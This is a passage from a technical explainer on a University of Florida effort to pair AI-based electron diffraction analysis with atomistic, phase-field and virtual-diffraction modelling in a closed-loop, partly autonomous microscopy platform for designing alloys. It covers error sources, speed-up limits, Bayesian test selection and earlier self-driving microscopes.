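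The network's accuracy was less impressive. On simulated patterns similar to its training data, its average error was 0.013 radians, or 0.7 degrees. On a new set with random orientations, the average rose to 9 degrees, partly because some orientations produce almost identical patterns. The researchers also tested it on real, very noisy data from copper crystals grown in a liquid, where template matching did better on average.

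Nathani, McCray and colleagues (2026) studied a much wider range of materials. In *Accelerating electron diffraction analysis using graph neural networks and attention mechanisms*, they trained a network on about 2.8 million simulated patterns to sort crystals into the seven basic symmetry classes, such as cubic and hexagonal. It classified 89.2% of 921,888 test patterns correctly, compared with 74.2% for an earlier method. Combining ten views of each material from different directions raised accuracy to 96.5%.

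They also scanned real nanoparticles of gold, which has a cubic crystal structure, but the network classified 44% of the positions as hexagonal and 8% as tetragonal. The hexagonal errors occur because a gold crystal viewed along the diagonal of its cubic cell has a six-fold pattern that is often indistinguishable from a hexagonal one. The network may have made the most reasonable choice from a single view, but a strength model that used the result would start with the wrong crystal structure.

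Scheunert and colleagues worked on the narrower problem of telling lithium nickel oxide from nickel oxide, which forms as a battery degrades. They trained several networks on about 3.7 million simulated patterns. Their convolutional network, a type that applies small filters across an image, was more than 97% accurate on simulated data. It could handle shifts and crops well beyond those in its training, which would cause errors in a template-matching program. It made almost no mistakes on a real sample of pure lithium nickel oxide, but it got only 60% right on a small set of real nickel oxide patterns.

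Two other designs classified all of the nickel oxide patterns correctly. One was a hybrid network that had also done well on simulated data, so its result is encouraging. The other had classified only about 80% of the simulated crystals correctly, and the researchers suspected that it was biased towards nickel oxide. A perfect score on a handful of patterns from one material is therefore not enough to tell which network would work best on a new alloy.

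### Removing noise and adding chemistry

A network can also clean up a noisy pattern before the main analysis. Researchers train it on pairs of simulated patterns, one clean and one with added noise, to recover the clean one from the noisy one. This allows shorter exposures, which are useful when the metal is changing. However, the network could remove a faint but real disk, which may be the first sign of a new precipitate.

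This kind of help matters even more for X-ray maps, because they contain so few counts. *Unsupervised Deep Learning for Limited-Angle STEM-EDX Tomography* (2026) introduced a method for building three-dimensional chemical maps from weak signals. It uses a "deep image prior", a network that researchers fit to one dataset without other training examples. The network tends to reproduce an image's broad structure before its random noise, so stopping the fitting at the right moment leaves a cleaner map. The test case was a computer-memory device, but a method that needs no training data would be just as useful for a new alloy, which has no earlier maps to learn from.

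The official title of the UF project promises to combine diffraction with chemistry, though the team has not announced how. One simple possibility is to extend the clustering method of Genc and colleagues with a term for the difference in composition:

d² = d_g² + w_r²d_r² + w_p²d_p² + w_c²d_c²

Two regions with nearly the same lattice but different amounts of niobium would then fall into separate groups. Other researchers have already clustered diffraction data together with X-ray maps, so this would not be a large step. The difficulty would be choosing w_c, because if it were too high, noise in the chemical map would split one phase into several.

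AI may also be able to estimate the chemistry from the diffraction patterns, which could save a lot of recording time. Kumar and Rakita trained a convolutional network to do this in *Prediction of EDS Maps from 4DSTEM Diffraction Patterns Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025). (EDS is energy-dispersive spectroscopy, the usual form of X-ray analysis in a microscope.) But the network can only use differences that appear in the patterns. If two compositions diffract almost identically, its estimate depends on what was common in its training data, so researchers would still need X-ray measurements to check it.

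### What a 100-fold speed-up would mean

If the platform reaches the 100-fold speed-up that UF expects, two weeks (336 hours) of analysis would take about 3.4 hours. A team could then run an experiment in the morning and plan the next one that afternoon. But that is still too slow to guide a one-hour experiment while it is running. The speed-up would have to be at least 336-fold for the analysis to finish within the hour, and considerably greater to leave time to act on the results.

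In its announcement, UF did not state which software, computer or dataset it used for the comparison, or whether the weeks include the time people spend on the work. A hundredth of two weeks is about 3.4 hours if "two weeks" means 336 calendar hours, but 48 minutes if it means 80 working hours.

Je and colleagues' speedup depended heavily on the baseline. Their network was 98 times faster than template matching when the network ran on a graphics processor and template matching ran on ordinary cores, but about 14 times faster when both ran on ordinary cores. *quantEM* now runs template matching on graphics processors too, so the gain over the best current software might be smaller. A 100-fold improvement is much more plausible over an older, mostly manual process than over that software.

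Human time sets another limit. If a faster program handles a fraction p of the original work and does it s times faster, the overall speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a program did 90% of the work 98 times faster, the whole job would go only about nine times faster, because the remaining 10% would take as long as before. To make the whole job more than 100 times faster, that remainder would have to be less than 1% of the work, however fast the software is. The team would therefore have to automate nearly all of the setting up and checking.

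Whether the software can keep up with the camera is a more useful measure for guiding an experiment. At its measured speed, Genc and Silverstein's program could find the disks in a scan of 256 by 256 positions in about 9 minutes, less than the 11 minutes that a camera taking 100 patterns per second needs to record them. A strain map could therefore be ready soon after the scan ends, even on a desktop computer. Keeping up with a camera that records 10,000 patterns per second would take about 80 times as much processing power, which HiPerGator could probably supply. Spearot's aim of "a more real-time interpretation" therefore looks realistic for strain. Identifying unfamiliar phases and combining them with chemical data will be harder at that speed, mainly because someone has to check the results.

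### Where the errors come from

Thickness is a common cause of error. In a very thin crystal, most electrons scatter once or not at all, and the pattern is fairly simple. In a thicker one, many scatter several times, which changes the brightness of the disks and can make their centres harder to locate. Scheunert and colleagues simulated samples 10 to 70 nanometres thick, and Nathani and colleagues used 20 nanometres. Genc and Silverstein scanned a titanium–niobium sample 170 nanometres thick, so networks trained on those simulations might do poorly on it.

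Researchers can add thicker crystals to the training data, or correct for the effect afterwards. The *quantEM* software can calculate multiple scattering and adjust the thickness, tilt and strain until the calculated pattern fits the recorded one. It can also combine scans made at several beam tilts, which averages out some of the unevenness. Neither method is ideal for live use, because the fitting takes extra time and the metal may change between scans.

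Overlapping crystals are hard to avoid in the alloys that interest the UF team. A particle 50 nanometres wide in a foil 170 nanometres thick has about 120 nanometres of other metal above or below it, so its pattern contains disks from both the particle and that metal. Some electrons also scatter from one crystal and then the other, and this double diffraction produces extra disks that belong to neither. Genc and colleagues found a group of patterns with an unusual lattice angle of 46.6 degrees along the boundaries between phases. They recognised these patterns as an effect of double diffraction, but an automated system could easily have reported them as a new phase.

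Scheunert and colleagues left overlapping grains out of their nickel oxide test because they had not trained the networks on patterns from such grains. They suggested adding these patterns to future training data. *quantEM* can also fit a pattern as a mixture of several known crystals and estimate the share of each, but only if the list of candidate crystals is complete.

A network that chooses from a fixed list has no way to report that the answer is missing. It usually converts its raw scores z into probabilities with the formula

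pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zₖ)

The probabilities always add up to 1, so if the list contains two phases and a pattern from a third produces scores of 4 and 0, the network assigns a probability of 98% to a wrong phase. Scheunert and colleagues had a similar problem with a heated sample whose edge was largely made up of structures intermediate between their two materials. Their main networks all marked a thin layer of nickel oxide there, but its position and thickness varied between networks. Metastable alloys often change gradually in the same way, so the UF team is likely to face this problem.

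Small choices in the simulation can also affect the results. Scheunert and colleagues' simulations left out any disk whose planes of atoms were too far from the angle that Bragg's law requires. When the researchers varied that cut-off and retrained the networks, every network classified the real nickel oxide patterns perfectly, but the maps of the heated sample became noisier. The convolutional network also assigned an entire grain to the wrong phase. Adding real patterns to the training data might help, but a typical scan contains only a few orientations, and researchers would have to prevent these from dominating the data.

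Some networks can estimate their own uncertainty. *Real-Time Atomic-Resolution Electron Phase Imaging without Probe Calibration via Ptychography-Supervised Learning* (2026) ran each pattern through a network ten times, switching off a random part of the network each time, and measured how much the results varied. They varied most at boundaries and defects, where the signal was ambiguous. This way of finding doubtful points takes little computation, but if the training data lacked a phase, all ten runs may give the same wrong answer.

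Je and colleagues recommended that a network give a range of possible orientations with a probability for each, since a pattern with only a few disks may fit more than one. They also checked the predictions more directly by simulating the pattern each predicted orientation should produce and comparing it with the recorded one. The UF platform could use the same check to send poor matches to slower software or to a person, though this would slow the analysis. In Je and colleagues' benchmark, sending 5% of the patterns back to template matching would add about 260 seconds to the network's 53 and reduce the speed-up from 98 times to about 17.

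## Physics-based models of how metals deform and change

The team plans to use physics-based models, which calculate a material's behaviour from physical laws, to predict how much load a metal can carry and what will happen to it after a thousand hours in an engine. These predictions require more than the map of phases, orientations and strains that AI can produce from diffraction patterns. UF's announcement did not name the modelling methods, so the best guide to them is Spearot and Gu's published work.

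A staff profile, the University of Florida's *Dr. Douglas E. Spearot*, lists his methods as atomistic simulation, discrete dislocation dynamics and phase-field modelling. Gu works mainly on phase-field models and the thermodynamic data they need. According to Missouri University of Science and Technology's *People*, he modelled alloys and manufacturing processes at Alcoa's technical centre before he became an academic in 2019. The platform will probably use some of these four methods:

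| Method | Inputs | Outputs | Typical size and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular dynamics | Atom positions, a force model, temperature, load | Motion of every atom, stress, dislocation speed | Up to a few hundred nanometres; nanoseconds |
| Dislocation dynamics | Dislocation lines, stiffness, resistance to their motion | Dislocation networks and the strain around them | About a micrometre; nanoseconds to milliseconds |
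| Thermodynamic calculation | Composition, temperature, a database of energies | Phases present at equilibrium, with their amounts and compositions | No size or time |
| Phase-field model | Those energies, interface energies, diffusion rates | Growth, shape and spacing of grains and precipitates | Nanometres to about a millimetre; microseconds to hours |

### Molecular dynamics

In molecular dynamics, a program follows every atom in a small block of metal. The researcher supplies the starting positions, the temperature, the load and a force model, which is a formula for the energy U of any arrangement of the atoms. The force on atom j is the downhill slope of that energy, and Newton's second law converts it into an acceleration:

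mⱼaⱼ = −∂U/∂rⱼ

Here m is the atom's mass, a is its acceleration and r is its position. The program calculates where all the atoms will be about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) later, recalculates the forces and repeats. Much longer steps would skip over the atoms' vibrations, which take roughly 100 femtoseconds.

For metals, the usual force model is the embedded-atom method:

U = Σ E(ρᵢ) + ½ Σ V(rᵢⱼ)

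V is the energy of a pair of atoms a distance rᵢⱼ apart, and E is the energy of placing atom i where its neighbours' electrons have density ρᵢ. Researchers adjust both functions until the model reproduces known properties, such as the metal's stiffness and lattice spacing.

The simulated blocks are tiny. *Timely and atomic-resolved high-temperature mechanical investigation of ductile fracture* describes a simulation of about 200,000 tungsten atoms in a bar 32 nanometres long and 10 wide, pulled at 973 kelvin (700 °C) until it failed. *Imaging the facet surface strain state of supported multi-faceted Pt nanoparticles* models a platinum particle about 200 nanometres across with 230 million atoms, but that calculation only involved finding the atoms' resting positions. A microscope scan 384 nanometres square, through a foil 170 nanometres thick, would cover about 1.4 billion atoms of a titanium–niobium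 alloy. Simulating a single diffraction pattern is much more manageable, because a beam 2.6 nanometres wide passes through only about 50,000 atoms of the same foil.

Molecular dynamics is especially useful for measuring how easily dislocations move. *Fractal structure, depinning, and hysteresis of dislocations in high-entropy alloys* (2024) followed pairs of dislocations through an alloy of iron, nickel, chromium, cobalt and copper. The researchers sheared the simulated alloy and recorded the stress and the dislocations' shape after every 0.05% of strain. Each dislocation split into two partial dislocations separated by a strip of wrongly stacked atoms.

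Spearot has studied the same five-element alloy. His University of Florida publication list, *Book Chapters*, includes a 2021 paper with Shen on dislocation mobility in the alloy and several on dislocations in aluminium. He also co-wrote a 2019 article on combining in situ electron microscopy with atomistic simulation, which is close to what the UF platform is meant to do.

### The gap in strain rate

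Simulated metals deform far faster than real ones. If a simulation stretches a metal by 1% in a nanosecond, the strain rate is

0.01 / 10⁻⁹ s = 10⁷ per second

An experiment that takes 100 seconds to reach the same strain has a rate of 10⁻⁴ per second, so the two rates differ by a factor of 10¹¹. Simulating the full 100 seconds would take 10¹⁷ steps, or about three million years at 1,000 steps a second. Adding processors gives only a limited speedup because each step starts from the result of the one before.

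The speed matters because heat helps dislocations past obstacles. Atoms vibrate constantly, and now and then a vibration is strong enough to push a dislocation over an energy barrier Q. The average wait is roughly

t = (1/ν) exp(Q/kT)

where ν is the number of attempts per second (about 10¹³), k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, a barrier of 0.6 electronvolts takes about a millisecond to cross. A laboratory test would hardly register the delay, but a nanosecond simulation would almost certainly end before the dislocation escaped. To keep the metal deforming, the simulation has to apply a higher stress, so it tends to overestimate strength. It may also produce a different mechanism from the one in the real metal.

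One solution is to calculate Q from the simulation and use the formula to estimate the rate over longer times. However, the exponential magnifies any error in Q. An error of 0.1 electronvolts changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 48 at room temperature and only about 3 at 1,100 kelvin (827 °C). The smaller factor is encouraging for work on heat-resistant alloys, but more mechanisms are active at that temperature, and the researchers would need a barrier for each.

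### Models of microstructure change

Precipitates grow too slowly for molecular dynamics to simulate. Atoms diffuse about √(Dt) in time t, where D is the diffusion coefficient. If D is 10⁻¹⁷ square metres per second, a plausible value for a hot alloy, they travel about 190 nanometres in an hour but only 0.0001 nanometres in a nanosecond, much less than the width of an atom. Researchers therefore use models that follow the metal's composition and structure without tracking individual atoms.

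The simplest of these is a thermodynamic calculation known as CALPHAD, short for "calculation of phase diagrams". A CALPHAD database contains a formula for the energy of each phase, which specialists have fitted to measurements and quantum-mechanical calculations. For a given composition and temperature, the program looks for the mixture of phases with the lowest total energy:

G = Σ nₐGₐ(xₐ, T)

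Here nₐ is the amount of phase a, xₐ is its composition and Gₐ is its energy per mole. The result is the state the alloy would eventually reach. The designer of a metastable alloy needs to know more than this, because the useful properties come from a state the alloy passes through on the way.

A phase-field model adds time and shape. It describes the metal with two quantities that vary from place to place: the composition c, and a number η that changes smoothly from 0 in one phase to 1 in another. The total energy is

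E = ∫ [f(c, η, T) + (κ₁/2)|∇c|² + (κ₂/2)|∇η|²] dV

The function f can come from a CALPHAD database, and the other two terms are the energy cost of an interface. At each step, the program changes c and η in the direction that lowers E:

∂c/∂t = ∇·(M∇μ) and ∂η/∂t = −L δE/δη

M sets how fast atoms diffuse, and L sets how fast interfaces move. μ = δE/δc is how much E changes when the composition changes at one point. The first equation describes only the movement of atoms, so it conserves the amount of each element.

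The same equations can predict the ripples that Silverstein and her colleagues found in their titanium–niobium alloy. A uniform mixture is unstable if f″, the curvature of the energy against composition, is negative. Small ripples then grow by themselves, and those that grow fastest have a wavelength of

λ = 2π √(2κ₁/|f″|)

Strain between the regions usually increases the spacing of the ripples. The UF team could measure this spacing with the microscope and compare it directly with such a prediction.

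Gu has already tested a phase-field model of metals that freeze quickly during 3D printing, in a paper he co-wrote, *Quantitative Phase-field Modeling of Nonequilibrium Microstructural Evolution in Rapid Solidification* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). The solid can advance so fast that it traps atoms of the added element before they can escape into the liquid. The model reproduced the shapes and spacings measured in experiments on an aluminium–silicon alloy and on titanium with 20% niobium. This is good evidence for Gu's methods, but how solid alloys change under heat is a different problem that would require new tests of the model.

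An earlier paper, *On the Phase-Field Modeling of Rapid Solidification* (Gu et al., 2021), examined which simplifications are safe by switching three effects on and off in turn: heat flow, solute trapping and the interface's resistance to moving. It found that a quantitative model has to include heat flow and the interface resistance. There will be the same pressure to simplify a model for live experiments, because it has to run quickly.

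Compounds with a fixed composition cause a more technical problem. Many models approximate the energy of such a compound with a steep parabola around the correct composition c₀. *CALPHAD-informed phase-field modeling of grain boundary microchemistry and precipitation in Al-Zn-Mg-Cu alloys* (2021) did this for a precipitate in an aluminium alloy, which gives

c = c₀ + μ/(2A)

where A is the steepness. The simulated compound therefore drifts from its true composition by μ/(2A). A steeper parabola reduces the drift but can make the calculation unstable. Gu (2025), in *A Phase-Field Model of Stoichiometric Compound in Solidification*, avoided the parabola by treating the formation of the compound as a chemical reaction and taking its energy straight from a CALPHAD database. He demonstrated the method on Al₃Zr, a compound of aluminium and zirconium.

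Computing power also limits these models. A real interface is around a nanometre wide, and the grid needs several points across it. Making the interface ten times wider would cut the number of points in three dimensions by a factor of 1,000, but would normally distort the result. *Phase-field model of alloy solidification far from chemical equilibrium* (2024) compensates by letting atoms diffuse faster inside the widened interface. For aluminium–silver alloys, the predicted compositions of the solid and liquid at high solidification speeds did not depend on the chosen width.

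Phase-field models can also simulate fracture, using a variable η that rises from 0 in intact metal to 1 in a crack. The crack grows where the elastic energy it releases exceeds the energy needed to create new surface. Spearot's list includes two such papers from 2025, one on the toughness of grain boundaries and one on how tiny voids start fractures in iron. Of his work, these papers are probably the most relevant to the toughness part of the project's official title.

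### Computing a diffraction pattern from simulated atoms

A simulation gives the position of every atom, whereas a microscope camera records a diffraction pattern. Researchers could try to work back from the pattern to the atoms, but the camera records only the brightness of the scattered waves and loses their phase, so different arrangements can produce the same pattern. Going the other way is much easier. Spearot and his former student Shawn Coleman have developed a method for it called virtual diffraction, which starts from the structure factor:

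F(k) = Σ fⱼ exp(2πi k·rⱼ)

The sum runs over all the atoms. The vector rⱼ is the position of atom j, fⱼ is how strongly that atom scatters the beam, and i is the square root of −1. The vector k is a point in the diffraction pattern, expressed in units of 1/length. The brightness, or intensity, is the squared size of F:

I(k) = F(k)F*(k) = |F(k)|²

where F* is the complex conjugate of F. Each atom contributes an arrow of length fⱼ whose direction depends on its position. In a row of N identical atoms a distance d apart, all the arrows point the same way when k = 1/d, so the intensity is N²f². When k = 1/(2d), neighbouring arrows point in opposite directions and cancel. The length of k equals 2 sin θ/λ, with λ now the beam's wavelength, so the bright spot at 1/d is Bragg's law in another form. The virtual spots therefore shift with strain just as the measured ones do.

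*Performance Improvement and Workflow Development of Virtual Diffraction Calculations* (Coleman, Wang and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that fills the space of possible k values with a fine mesh and calculates the intensity at every point. For an electron pattern, it keeps the points on a sphere of radius 1/λ, the only ones electrons can reach without losing energy. Older methods calculated the intensity only where researchers expected spots, whereas a full mesh would also show an unexpected phase in a metastable alloy.

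The full mesh takes a lot of computing. The researchers' test case, an X-ray calculation for 256,000 nickel atoms and about 9 million mesh points, required 2.3 trillion terms. They reorganised the program and added coprocessors, which made it run 61 times faster on 16 computer nodes than the original did on one.

Coleman and Spearot first used the method on grain boundaries in nickel. In *Virtual diffraction analysis of Ni 010 symmetric tilt grain boundaries*, Coleman, Spearot and Capolungo (2013) found that the patterns could distinguish two boundaries with the same small angle between the grains but different arrangements of dislocations. For boundaries with larger angles, the X-ray profiles differed only subtly. In *Bridging atomistic simulations and experiments via virtual diffraction*, Coleman, Tschopp and colleagues later compared virtual patterns with real ones and confirmed how the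 crystals of aluminium and aluminium oxide line up where they meet.

The calculation is now part of LAMMPS, a widely used molecular dynamics program, so other groups can match their simulations to a specific experiment. In *Phase transformation path in Aluminum under ramp compression*, researchers gave the simulated X-rays the same wavelengths as the real ones, 0.148 and 0.121 nanometres, and compared the simulated and measured diffraction patterns directly. The UF team could do the same with 200-kilovolt electrons. If a simulated phase produced spots in the wrong places, they could rule it out without locating individual atoms in the real sample.

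The formula assumes that each electron scatters only once, which holds only for thin, weakly scattering samples (*ab initio description of bonding for transmission electron microscopy*, 2020). In the team's thicker foils, multiple scattering would affect the spots' brightness much more than their positions, so virtual diffraction should be more reliable for strain than for details that depend on brightness. Fuller calculations are possible but slower. *Dynamical Simulation of On-axis Transmission Kikuchi and Spot Diffraction Patterns* (2026) included multiple scattering and energy loss, and reproduced many features of patterns from a scanning electron microscope. The UF team would also have to allow for the disks its focused beam produces.

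### A test on deformed tantalum

Spearot's group has also applied virtual diffraction to dislocation dynamics, which tracks only the dislocations, as lines in an elastic solid. A common rule for the speed of a line is

v = (τ − τ₀)b/B

where τ is the shear stress, τ₀ is the friction of the lattice, b is the size of the slip step and B is the drag. Molecular dynamics can supply τ₀ and B, which is how results at the scale of atoms reach a larger model.

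In *Data-driven analysis of neutron diffraction line profiles* (2022), Tallman, Pokharel and colleagues, including Spearot, simulated 193 dislocation networks in cubes of tantalum 0.5 to 1.7 micrometres wide. The strain around a dislocation slightly varies the spacing between planes of atoms, which widens the diffraction peaks. The researchers calculated the peaks for every network and trained a statistical model on 177 of the networks to estimate dislocation density from the shape of the peaks. They then applied the model to neutron measurements of 11 real samples compressed by 0.8 to 40%.

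The estimates broadly agreed with those of an established method. They also covered the two least deformed samples, for which the established method gave no result. Density matters because it sets part of the metal's strength, through Taylor's law:

σ = αMGb√ρ

Here σ is the stress needed to keep the metal deforming, ρ is the length of dislocation per unit volume, G is the shear modulus, and α and M are constants for the material. In the more accurate version of the model, individual predictions for one sample typically varied by a factor of about five, so the researchers averaged 80 of them. Because strength depends on the square root of dislocation density, a fivefold error in density changes the strength by a factor of only 2.2, but that is still too large an error for choosing between two similar alloys.

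Tallman and colleagues compressed the real samples at a rate of 0.001 per second, but loaded the simulated ones for only about a tenth of a nanosecond, at stresses of several gigapascals. Because the strain rates differed, they let each simulated dislocation network relax into a stable arrangement and compared only the final state. This method can describe the dislocations at one moment, but it cannot predict how they would develop during a slow test. The real peaks had broader tails than the simulated ones, partly because the simulations used single crystals and the real samples contained many grains.

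The study also cites earlier simulations of how dislocations escape from a thinned foil, which showed that the remaining dislocations are likely to reorient. The UF team could use dislocation dynamics to estimate how many dislocations the material contained before it was thinned.

### Machine-learned force models

All of these results depend on the force model. Quantum-mechanical calculations give more reliable forces than the embedded-atom method, but their computing time rises steeply with the number of atoms, so researchers can usually treat only a few hundred. As a compromise, researchers run thousands of small quantum calculations and train a machine-learned model to reproduce the energies and forces. The model normally calculates each atom's energy from its neighbours within about 0.6 nanometres and adds the energies together. Computing time therefore rises only in proportion to the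 number of atoms, which makes simulations of millions of atoms possible.

For alloys, the models' energies typically differ from the quantum calculations by a few thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, and their forces by around 0.1 electronvolts per ångström (a tenth of a nanometre). Some of the energies that control strength are just as small. In alloys like the five-element one that Spearot studied, the strip between two partial dislocations may add only about 20 millijoules of energy per square metre, or 0.007 electronvolts for each atom in the plane. Errors partly cancel when researchers compare two similar arrangements of atoms, so they cannot tell from the average error whether a model describes dislocations accurately and have to test that separately.

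A simulation with a better force model still needs femtosecond steps, and each step usually takes longer to compute than with the embedded-atom method, so the simulation does not cover a longer time. The better force model helps close the gap in strain rate indirectly, by giving more accurate energy barriers and dislocation speeds for use in models that do cover longer times. In *A first-principles and CALPHAD-assisted phase-field model for microstructure evolution*, Thakur and colleagues (2023) built a similar chain for molybdenum–vanadium alloys, from quantum calculations through CALPHAD to a phase-field model.

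Researchers are also training force models on experimental data. The University of Michigan's *Letting Atomic Simulations Learn From Phase Diagrams* (2026) describes a method for training them on phase diagrams, which could help with materials for turbine engines. The method addresses a weakness of models trained only on quantum calculations, which inherit the errors in those calculations. Even a small error in energy can make a model predict the wrong stable phase.

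The machine-learned force models on Spearot's publication list are for ceramics such as silicon carbide, so the team may have to find or train one for its metals. For the titanium–niobium alloys in Silverstein's experiments, the model would have to cover both metals, the oxygen, and dislocations in several phases. Oxygen makes up only about 1% of the atoms in some of these alloys but causes much of the strengthening, so a model could have a low average error and still be wrong about oxygen.

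## Connecting experiment and model in a closed loop

In the University of Florida's announcement, Ravit Silverstein described the AI framework as a closed loop that runs experimental and modelling data "to get some sort of connection between the two". Software in such a loop could steer the microscope during a session, correct the model afterwards, or choose the next alloy to make.

### What the software could decide

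Correcting the model fits Silverstein's description best, because it needs both an experiment and a simulation. Steering the experiment also has some support, since Doug Spearot wants diffraction patterns read closer to real time. But faster readings mainly help a person steer, and UF has not announced that software will move the beam or change the load by itself.

The project's official title refers to closed-loop design of alloys, so the platform will probably suggest compositions or heat treatments, but UF describes no robots or automated furnaces to make the alloys. Researchers would still have to melt, heat-treat and thin each new alloy, which usually takes days. By comparison, they can change the temperature of a sample already in the microscope within seconds.

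UF also calls the platform "autonomous", which here can describe the analysis and perhaps the microscope, but hardly the whole process of developing an alloy. *Mind the Gap* (Guinan, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) borrows two terms from the car industry for degrees of autonomy in microscopy. A "co-pilot" helps the operator. The paper's example is NanoCartographer, a program that records the sample's orientation and converts crystal directions into stage tilts. A "full self-driving" microscope would select the regions, move the stage and assess the images without help.

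They also set four conditions for scientists to accept an autonomous system. People must be able to understand its models to some degree, and the system must interpret data better than a person can, work during the experiment, and run on the microscope's own hardware. A physics-based model should help UF meet the first condition, because a researcher can check a predicted energy or particle spacing against theory. Meeting the fourth depends largely on what Thermo Fisher contributes.

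People could also keep the final say over each action. The University of Chicago's *‘AI advisor’ helps scientists steer autonomous labs* describes a system for electronic materials that gives researchers information and lets them decide whether to act on it. An early version of the UF platform may well work like this. The software could reasonably decide where to scan next and whether a scan is usable. People would probably still choose the alloy, set the limits on temperature and load, and decide whether to accept an unfamiliar phase as real.

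### One cycle, step by step

The composition ripples in Silverstein's titanium–niobium alloy make a convenient example of how a cycle could run. The numbers here are invented.

The researchers heat a thin sample to 400 °C and record diffraction patterns and a chemical map. From these, the software measures a ripple spacing of 10 nanometres, whereas the phase-field model had predicted 8. In that model, the spacing is proportional to √(κ₁/|f″|), where κ₁ is the energy penalty for interfaces and f″ is the curvature of the energy. To match the measurement, the ratio κ₁/|f″| has to rise by a factor of (10/8)², or about 1.56.

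Many combinations of κ₁ and f″ have that ratio, and they make different predictions for other temperatures. The next test should therefore be at another temperature, on a fresh sample, because the heat has already changed this one. Suppose the spacing at 500 °C is 12 nanometres. If κ₁ is constant and |f″| shrinks steadily to zero at a temperature Tₛ, above which the uniform mixture no longer separates in this way, then

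(Tₛ − 400) / (Tₛ − 500) = (12/10)² = 1.44

and Tₛ is about 727 °C. The corrected model now predicts a spacing of 16 nanometres at 600 °C, and the researchers can test that. If they measure 25, changing the numbers again is probably the wrong response. The model may lack something, such as the strain between the regions.

At the speeds Genc and Silverstein measured on a desktop computer, recording a scan and finding its disks would take about 20 minutes, so the team could run about three cycles an hour if the remaining steps were quick. Thermodynamic calculations can be quick, but large phase-field or molecular dynamics simulations usually are not, so for those the team would need a simplified model for live use or a library of precomputed results.

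### Choosing the next test

The team has not published its algorithm for choosing tests. A common one is Bayesian optimisation, in which a program predicts the result of every possible test, estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and updates both after each measurement. *STEMGym* (2026), a benchmark for automated electron microscopy, lists several earlier projects that used Bayesian optimisation to guide a microscope towards the interesting parts of a sample.

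Suppose the team wants the heat-treatment temperature that gives the strongest alloy, and estimates strength from the spacing of the precipitates. The best result so far is b = 1.90 gigapascals, at 480 °C. For each untested temperature, the program has a predicted strength μ and an uncertainty σ. It can then calculate the expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a test would beat b, counting a worse result as zero:

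EI = (μ − b)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (μ − b)/σ

φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z.

| Temperature | Predicted strength | Uncertainty | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 °C | 1.80 GPa | 0.05 GPa | 0.4 MPa |
| 500 °C | 1.90 GPa | 0.05 GPa | 20 MPa |
| 600 °C | 1.80 GPa | 0.20 GPa | 40 MPa |

The program predicts a higher strength at 500 °C but picks 600 °C, because so little is known about 600 °C that the alloy might be much stronger there.

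Now suppose the test gives y = 1.70 gigapascals, with a measurement error s of 0.10. The new prediction for 600 °C is an average of the old one and the measurement, weighted by how certain each is:

μ_new = (μ/σ² + y/s²) / (1/σ² + 1/s²) = 1.72

The uncertainty falls from 0.20 to 0.09 and the expected improvement falls to 0.7 megapascals, so the program moves on to 500 °C. A full version of the program would also adjust its predictions for nearby temperatures.

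This formula suits a search for the best alloy. If the aim is to correct a model, it makes more sense to run the test with the most uncertain outcome, even when nobody expects it to yield a strong alloy.

Tests also differ in how long they take. *From Photons to Electrons* (Slautin, Barakati and colleagues, 2026) divided the value of each measurement by a penalty for reaching it. In the simulated microscope, the penalty was 1 for another particle in the same field of view. For a particle 30 micrometres away, it was 8, because the stage had to travel for 3 seconds and the microscope then needed 5 seconds of retuning. The distant particle was worth measuring only if it was expected to yield at least eight times as much information as a nearby one.

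The electron beam can also damage the sample. Guinan and colleagues gave typical doses of about 1,000 electrons per square ångström for an image and 100,000 for electron energy loss spectroscopy, one of the methods the UF team could use to measure oxygen. A program that didn't account for dose might select the chemical measurement every time and damage the sample before the heating test had properly begun.

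### Microscopes that steer themselves

The Autonomous Electron Microscope, or AutoEM, is one of the best-known attempts at a self-driving instrument. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed it with the microscope manufacturer JEOL. *An Automated Scanning Transmission Electron Microscope Guided by Sparse Data Analytics* (2021) describes a design in which a central program sends commands to the stage, beam and cameras, and passes the images to a second program that classifies what is in them.

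To train the classifier, the user divides an early image into small squares and assigns only 2 to 10 of them to each class. The researchers demonstrated this on flakes of molybdenum trioxide, which look like plates when they lie flat and like rods when they stand on edge. The microscope recorded a fixed grid of images, and the software labelled the flakes and noted their coordinates. For the closed-loop stage, they proposed that the user would pick a type of flake and the microscope would return to each one for a closer look. The user can change the classes partway through, which would be useful if something unexpected appeared during a heating experiment.

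The mechanical stage was a serious weakness. It could not return to a position precisely enough for higher magnification, so the researchers limited their closed-loop method to low magnification. Four years later, Guinan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on AutoEM, still had this problem. When they programmed a series of equal steps, the actual steps varied substantially, and the errors accumulated. A UF scan might cover a square only 384 nanometres across, so a stage error of half a micrometre would move the scan completely off its target. Deflecting the beam is more precise, but its range is limited, and the sample also moves during heating or pulling. The UF software would therefore have to find its target again in each new image.

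McMurty, in *Big Award for Understanding the Tiny*, wrote that AutoEM is up to 1,000 times faster than traditional methods, but did not specify the analysis or the baseline, so the figure is hard to compare with the factor of 100 that UF hopes for. Steven Spurgeon, who led AutoEM's development, described AI to Drexel Magazine, in *Steven Spurgeon, 38*, as a "co-pilot" for decisions during an experiment. He hopes for a fully self-driving research system within five years.

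Newer systems make decisions in more sophisticated ways, but researchers have tested much of this only in simulation. *Fast closed-loop STEM navigation using vision-language models with typed decisions*, a November 2026 paper, used AI models that interpret both images and text to navigate simulated images of a grain boundary. Slautin and colleagues simulated up to 300 rounds of Bayesian optimisation on particles containing as many as five elements. As the program learned, the share of particles it measured in each field of view fell, reaching about 50–60% for three elements. On a real microscope, they tested only how well the system could find nanoparticles and identify their composition, and left the full loop for later work.

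### A loop that corrects its own model

AMASE, the Autonomous Materials Search Engine, is closer to what Silverstein described, though it uses X-rays and a much simpler metal. In *Real-time experiment-theory closed-loop interaction for autonomous materials science* (2024), Liang, Wang and colleagues used it to map the phase diagram of tin and bismuth, which shows the phases present at each composition and temperature. Their sample was a film half a micrometre thick whose tin content rose from 71% at one end to 95% at the other.

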